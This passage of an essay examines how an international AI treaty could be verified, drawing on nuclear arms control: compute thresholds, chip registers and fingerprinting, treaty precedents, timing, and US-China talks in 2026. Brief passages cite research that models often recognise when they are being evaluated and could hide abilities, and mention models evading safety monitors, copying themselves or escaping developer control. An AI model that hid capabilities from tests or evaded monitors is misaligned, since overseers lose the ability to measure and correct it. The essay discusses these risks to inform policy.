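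Cheating is a more serious problem for a treaty. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but others could be subtler. A developer could lower the probability of every correct token by a tenth, and reverse the change at any time. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If OpenAI's scores use natural logarithms, that is about half the difference between the scores of GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's newest models.

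To catch such manipulation, auditors would have to read the company's training programs and data. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, because they expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and companies to improve the rules over time. They are more worried that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit barred companies from using them. A company that left the agreement could then advance very quickly. The stored warheads that START I allowed created the same danger of breakout.

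Comparing loss across companies is also difficult, because each company uses its own texts and divides them into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test texts.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check these. They measure the danger more directly, but they depend on testers finding everything a model can do, and on access that a foreign government would find very hard to get. Both plans are better suited to companies that want to cooperate than to two governments that expect each other to cheat.

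### A scheme that starts from chips

After reviewing the nuclear record, Baker considered that harder case by looking at rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips. He took the central technical idea from Yonadav Shavit, who proposed in 2023 that the chips store evidence of what they had been used to train. Combined with methods from the nuclear treaties, the scheme would work roughly as follows.

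Each government would start by declaring its advanced chips and the data centres that hold them, much as START I required for missiles. Baker notes that nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. However, a list of data centres would also show an adversary what to attack. A government that revealed its silos could still rely on its submarines, but a country's AI industry has no equivalent reserve.

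Inspectors would then record new chips as they left the factory and follow them to a declared site. This would be easier because few factories can make the most advanced chips. American monitors did something similar with missiles at Votkinsk, but chips are easier to smuggle because they fit in a suitcase, while a missile needs a railway wagon. Inspectors would therefore have to return to the data centres to confirm that the chips were still there.

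Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing or altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. This holds whether the declared stock is 100,000 chips or a million. If only 0.1 per cent are missing or altered, the same sample has a 26 per cent chance, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance. By comparison, New START allowed inspectors to count the warheads on ten missiles a year.

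The next task is to check what the chips have been doing. In Shavit's method, a chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the weights, and nobody can work back from it to the weights themselves. The developer keeps the training data, the program and copies of the model at intervals. To check a training run:

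1. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a sample of chips.
2. The developer shows which saved copy of a model matches each fingerprint.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats a stretch of the training, starting from one saved copy, and confirms that it leads to the next.
4. The computer tests whether the run obeyed the rules and reports only the answer.

One of Baker's example rules would require training to stop once a model reached a certain score on an agreed test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The computer could run that test without showing inspectors the model, much as soft covers hid the design of warheads. But the result would be only as reliable as the chip and the computer. An altered chip might store false fingerprints, so inspectors would still need to examine the hardware.

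The last task is to search for data centres that a government has not declared. Baker's review of nuclear methods covers satellites, human sources, shared intelligence, purchasing records and inspections of suspicious sites. Electricity use is another clue. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in discussions of AI regulation, would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days and about 40 megawatts of power. That is as much as a small town uses and would be hard to hide. A run a tenth of that size would need about 4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

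International inspectors at first missed several secret nuclear sites, and a similar search under an AI agreement could miss sites too. The inspectors did better once they could follow up intelligence and visit suspicious places more freely.

### Cost, and how ready the methods are

Baker roughly estimated the burden of inspections, counting both money and interruptions to data centres, and found it similar to or lower than the one governments already accept to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The estimate covers only AI development that needs large amounts of data-centre computing, and it assumes that nobody can evade the rules with ordinary consumer chips. It also leaves out the cost of adding security features to the chips, which Baker thought further research could keep acceptable. The estimate dates from 2023, before much of the recent growth in data centres, so it is better evidence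 of the burden's rough scale than of its present size.

His optimism depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways of checking hardware that protect private data. It also depends on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they could extend quickly if they later agreed to more. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. International inspectors, for example, started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

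A 2025 RAND report by Baker and several colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by encouraging whistleblowers. Many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the same year, was more encouraging and found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

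The field was still small in August 2026, when *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology.

Keeping records of what chips do is easier than making the records hard to fake. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every task its chips perform, including the hours, the user, the model and the data. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with extra measures. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, a company with 500,000 chips could misreport the work of 30,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That error would be acceptable in a rule about how companies divide their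 computing, but not in a ban on individual training runs.

### What the design of past treaties suggests

In 2026 Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for lessons for AI in Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties among many countries, an international body supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. One reason to use an international body is that thirty countries form 435 pairs, far too many for separate arrangements. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

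International bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing patterns would automatically trigger an inspection, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

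Recruiting inspectors would probably be difficult. International weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to keep rewriting their procedures, since AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

They propose a treaty with many members, but the United States and China might well begin with a bilateral agreement, which would probably look more like START I. All ten clauses in the database that protect satellites and other national technical means from interference come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Such clauses would be useful in any AI agreement that relied on satellites to find data centres.

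*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features and gives the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and how much inspectors may see. START I scored highest, at 59, followed by New START at 57, the INF Treaty at 54 and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran at 49. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, though it covers some of the most dangerous weapons. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged just 14 points more than those on low-risk ones.

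Wan and colleagues conclude that politics matters as much as danger in determining how strict verification is, and that the top treaties had strict verification because both sides had equal reason and ability to demand it. This explanation fits the superpower treaties but not the Iran agreement, in which only one side accepted limits and inspectors. Pressure from stronger countries can apparently replace equality. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and automatic triggers more readily than deep access to models and training data.

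The scores measure what a treaty provides for, not how likely it is to detect cheating, which limits their use for judging an agreement on AI. An agreement that relied entirely on satellites would score low even if the satellites worked well, as they did for counting silos.

### Hidden chips and better methods

A chip-based scheme would start with an incomplete inventory, because companies have bought huge numbers of chips that nobody tracks. If a country owned two million chips and inspectors could trace 95 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 could carry out three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with bomb material, but plutonium stays usable for decades, while a hidden stock of chips loses value within years as the chips wear out and newer ones outperform them.

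But better training methods make old chips more useful. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. Anthropic had once supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. By the earlier arithmetic, the lower threshold cuts the number of chips to look for from 29,000 to 2,900.

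In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter called the disclosure bad news for nearly every proposed agreement that relies on monitoring chips. Another replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Both points are reasonable. A threshold might still catch the largest projects, but it would miss some dangerous ones and would have to keep falling.

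The closest nuclear precedent is the MIRV, a missile payload of several warheads that can each hit a different target. The superpowers' counting rule for MIRVs relied on flight tests that foreign radars could track, but a new algorithm doesn't require a test that outsiders can see. Negotiators could copy the counting rule by assuming that every large group of chips used the best known methods, but a developer's best methods might be secret.

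### Copies, secrets and everyday use

The copying of model weights has no real nuclear precedent, because the original stays in place and an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would for a warhead. Chip monitoring would still limit how many copies a thief could run, but it would not stop a small group from running one on a few machines. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no inspector can recall them. An agreement would therefore have to require strong security before a dangerous model existed.

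The access that governments gave missile inspectors is a much better precedent for handling commercial secrets. AI companies have more to lose than those governments did, because their methods are their main product and a rival could use them almost immediately. But Pachocki and McCandlish thought the public interest in safety or regulation mattered more than secrecy, and published figures that they said would help competitors. This suggests that some secrecy is negotiable, though releasing a few numbers is a much smaller step than admitting foreign inspectors.

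The hardest everyday problem may be telling training apart from ordinary use. The same chips can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of it consists of a model producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Civil nuclear power offers a partial precedent, since an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors can weigh and test nuclear material, whereas a chip keeps no lasting trace of last month's work unless designed to.

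Until such chips or monitoring devices are ready, a complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites confirming the shutdown. Better verification tools would let governments switch the data centres back on for permitted work.

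## When should limits on AI be negotiated?

Governments have good reasons to start registering chips, testing verification tools and setting up contacts now, before agreeing on any limits. The limits are harder to time, because some chances to check an agreement may disappear while governments wait, but nobody has yet defined the dangerous capability precisely enough for a treaty. In 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, steps that resemble the US-Soviet hotline of 1963 much more than the nuclear limits of 1972.

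### The case for acting early

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition with four main rules:

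- Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Developers declare training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors monitor them.
- Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading chip of 2022, into declared and monitored data centres.
- Nobody does research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

Sixteen such chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who stayed just below the limit for unmonitored chips could not train a banned model quickly enough to be useful. Better training methods would undo this safeguard, so the draft also restricts research. The research restriction would be the hardest rule to enforce, because a new method can start as an idea on a whiteboard.

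Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but that new methods could weaken it later. They acknowledge that the political will to do so does not exist. Outside estimates put GPT-3, from 2020, below the treaty's limit on training and GPT-4, from 2023, above it, so developers would have to stop making models of a size they have been making for years.

Other supporters of early action want to ban particular uses and abilities. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples of what to prohibit include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human permission. Governments could accept such rules more easily than a halt to training, but compliance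 would be harder to check.

Both groups rely on the fact that nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. After that, an agreement has to restrain anyone with enough chips to run a copy, rather than a few companies. Nuclear history also gives a political reason to negotiate early, because weapons programmes gained supporters as they grew. By 1969, the Pentagon did not want to pause its MIRV tests even for a year.

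### Is there a point of no return?

Before it finished flight-testing MIRVs, the United States could have offered a ban that both sides could verify. The remaining work took place inside factories and silos, where the other side could not check it. An AI counterpart would be an event that left rivals unable to verify a limit they could have verified before.

Governments would lose the ability to verify limits on a dangerous model most abruptly if its weights were released. If a developer published them or a thief copied them, no government could confirm that nobody else had the model. Governments would lose control of that model, but they could still check limits on training larger ones, so an agreement would remain possible.

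The spread of untracked chips would make a complete inventory impossible, as the build-up of bomb material had by the early 1950s. But old chips lose their value, so inspectors who tracked every new chip from the factory could gradually regain a good estimate of the stock of useful chips.

More efficient training could do more lasting damage. In 2024 researchers led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. If better methods cut the computing a hundredfold, the developer would need about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which could be hidden in a large office building. At Ho's central estimate, that reduction would take 53 months, less time than passed between Johnson's letter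 to Kosygin and the signing of SALT I. Ho's data end in 2023, so the present pace may differ.

This would defeat a limit meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. It would do less harm to a limit on the most advanced models, because developers trying to surpass those models would probably still want the largest data centres they could get.

Automated research could remove a different source of evidence, the employees who might report a violation. If AI systems did most of the work, fewer people would know about a secret project.

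Limits on capability could fail even sooner, because they depend on tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. A model that recognised a test could hide an ability its developers did not know about. Better ways of examining a model's inner workings might solve this problem.

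Cheaper training is the closest parallel to the end of MIRV testing, because it would make an activity that outsiders can now detect look like ordinary business. But the Pentagon had a test schedule, so Congress could work out in October 1969 how many months remained, whereas nobody can say when a dangerous training run will become small enough to hide. Governments may learn that this has happened only afterwards, from a disclosure like Anthropic's in December 2026.

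### The speed of talks and the speed of chips

Formal SALT talks took 30 months, and 64 months passed between Johnson's first letter in January 1967 and the signing. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates how fast the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. If that pace held, then after *m* months quarterly sales would have grown by a factor of

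2^(*m*/9)

| Period | Length | Growth in quarterly chip sales over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik summit to INF Treaty, 1986–87 | 14 months | about 3 times |
| First American MIRV test to deployment, 1968–70 | about 22 months | about 5 times |
| Formal SALT talks, 1969–72 | 30 months | about 10 times |
| Johnson's letter to signature, 1967–72 | 64 months | about 140 times |

The Soviet missile force grew from 900 ICBM launchers in 1968 to 1,618 in 1972, counting those under construction. That growth alarmed Washington, though the force did not quite double in four years. At Epoch's pace, chip sales would grow about fortyfold in four years. If negotiators began with a fixed ceiling on each country's total computing power, it would therefore probably be obsolete before they finished. They could instead write a formula that changes over time, or limit the size of individual training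 runs.

Capability does not rise in proportion to computing power, so the comparison does not show that AI becomes ten times more capable or dangerous in 30 months. Much of the growth comes from more powerful chips, so inspectors would not have ten times as many chips to count. The pace also may not last. Epoch's figures show annual growth slowing from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, and another 64 months of doubling would probably run into shortages of money, electricity or factory capacity.

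SALT is also a poor guide to how long talks must take, because much of the delay came from the Soviet wish to catch up, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and a change of American president. In 1963 negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, once their governments had decided to leave out underground tests. They could move quickly because experts had spent years working out which explosions each side could detect.

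### The case for waiting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments know enough to impose drastic limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. If so, governments will have time to respond to particular harms. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They warn that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

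The argument is strong against a treaty whose terms would be hard to change, but weaker against collecting information, which would also help to show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Slow adoption offers little protection if a system causes harm inside the laboratory or if one determined group gets hold of a stolen model.

American leaders have resisted limits for economic reasons. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. On 19 November 2026, Trump spoke against worldwide rules at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to make safety rules together, so his objection may not extend to an agreement with China.

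Chinese leaders might have reason to wait for parity before negotiating, as Soviet leaders did. China has less access to advanced chips, and the United States tightened its export restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese leaders could see a ceiling on chips as a way to make the American lead permanent. If China will not negotiate until it has caught up, export controls that keep it behind will also postpone an agreement.

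Whether a limit would freeze one country in second place depends partly on what it restricts. MIRI's proposed ceiling on training runs would not, because it is below the size of runs that developers in both countries have already done. But both countries would have to cut back, and the superpowers found cuts much harder to accept than ceilings above their existing forces.

Leaders may also need a shock before they act. The hotline and the test ban both followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But shocks can also prevent negotiation. The invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped Johnson's talks before they began. After a serious AI accident, each government might blame the other or decide that it needed better AI for its own defence. The accident might also be the disaster that an agreement was meant to prevent. Waiting for a shock is therefore a poor plan, though governments can prepare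 to use one.

### Preparing before agreeing on limits

Many researchers, including Baker, favor building the means to check limits before governments agree on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which MIRI published six months before the draft treaty, calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development. Governments could build it before agreeing to use it.

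Registering new chips would be a useful first step because the stock grows so quickly. If sales double every nine months and old chips stay in use, total computing power also doubles every nine months and would grow tenfold during 30 months of talks. A register that covered every new chip from the first day of talks would include about 90 per cent of all computing power by the end, without anyone having to find the older chips. If governments started the register only when they signed, the untracked stock would be ten times as large.

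Even a register would involve the transparency-security trade-off. It could expose data centres to attack and show the United States which restricted chips smugglers had brought into China. Governments might begin with chips that leave the factory after an agreed date, and let owners report regional totals before exact sites.

Engineers from both countries could also test verification tools together on models with no commercial or military value. The Geneva experts of 1958 succeeded at a similarly narrow task, but opponents of a test ban soon used new findings to raise more objections. Technical work can always uncover another way to cheat, so governments need to decide beforehand how much risk they will accept.

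Preparation can become an excuse for delay. The United States kept testing MIRVs while the SALT delegations held their first meetings in Helsinki. The nuclear powers did better in 1958, when they stopped test explosions within days of opening negotiations and did not resume them until 1961. A similar pause in the largest training runs would be hard to verify with current tools, but even a short one would show whether either government was willing to give anything up.

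### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Contacts in 2026 began in May, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to hold a new dialogue. When Xi later summarized what the leaders had decided that month, in Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he mentioned only the broader aim of "constructive strategic stability".

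The new US-China dialogue on AI had met once by 24 September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials meeting in New York had discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats.

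Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week, and at the end of the visit both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026".

The White House text calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference would matter in a treaty, because a rule about superintelligence could cover either every chatbot or only systems that do not yet exist.

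On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not say when the US-China AI dialogue would meet and referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries were still setting up the channel, which would let either promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

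The November round was still due on the 17th, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later, but that conversation was not the working dialogue they had promised.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. In the official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump suggests closer cooperation on superintelligence. The readout does not mention military AI or any agreed rules.

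The American side made the stronger claims. On 20 November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules jointly, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

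BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and the Chinese readout does not use the phrase. The article also reports Trump's remark that the two leaders had talked about superintelligence without discussing its definition.

Official readouts leave things out, so China's silence does not prove that Xi disagreed. But in 2024 both governments included the promise about nuclear weapons in their accounts of the meeting, which is better evidence of a shared commitment than Bessent's remark. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work.

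Outsiders could hardly check the pledge. A drone that waits for a human to approve each attack may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step.

The dialogue is closer to the exchanges of 1967 than to SALT I, because none of these steps limits what either country may build. In 1967 Kosygin agreed in principle to talks, but they did not begin for more than two years. American and Chinese officials have moved faster, first meeting about four months after the agreement in May. They meet within the trade negotiations, which gives them regular contact but also ties AI safety to tariffs and chip exports. Beijing may ask for easier access to chips in return for cooperation, much as Nixon tried to link arms control to Vietnam.

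The incident channel most resembles the hotline, but governments have published far less about the channel. The hotline agreement of June 1963 specified teleprinters in both capitals, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. The line was working by the end of August. In September 1971, during the SALT talks, the two superpowers also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

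Countries making a similar promise about AI would have to agree on which incidents count, such as the theft of a powerful model or the escape of a system from its developer's control. Companies would often know about these incidents before their governments did, so each country would need a domestic rule requiring companies to report them quickly enough for the warning to be useful.
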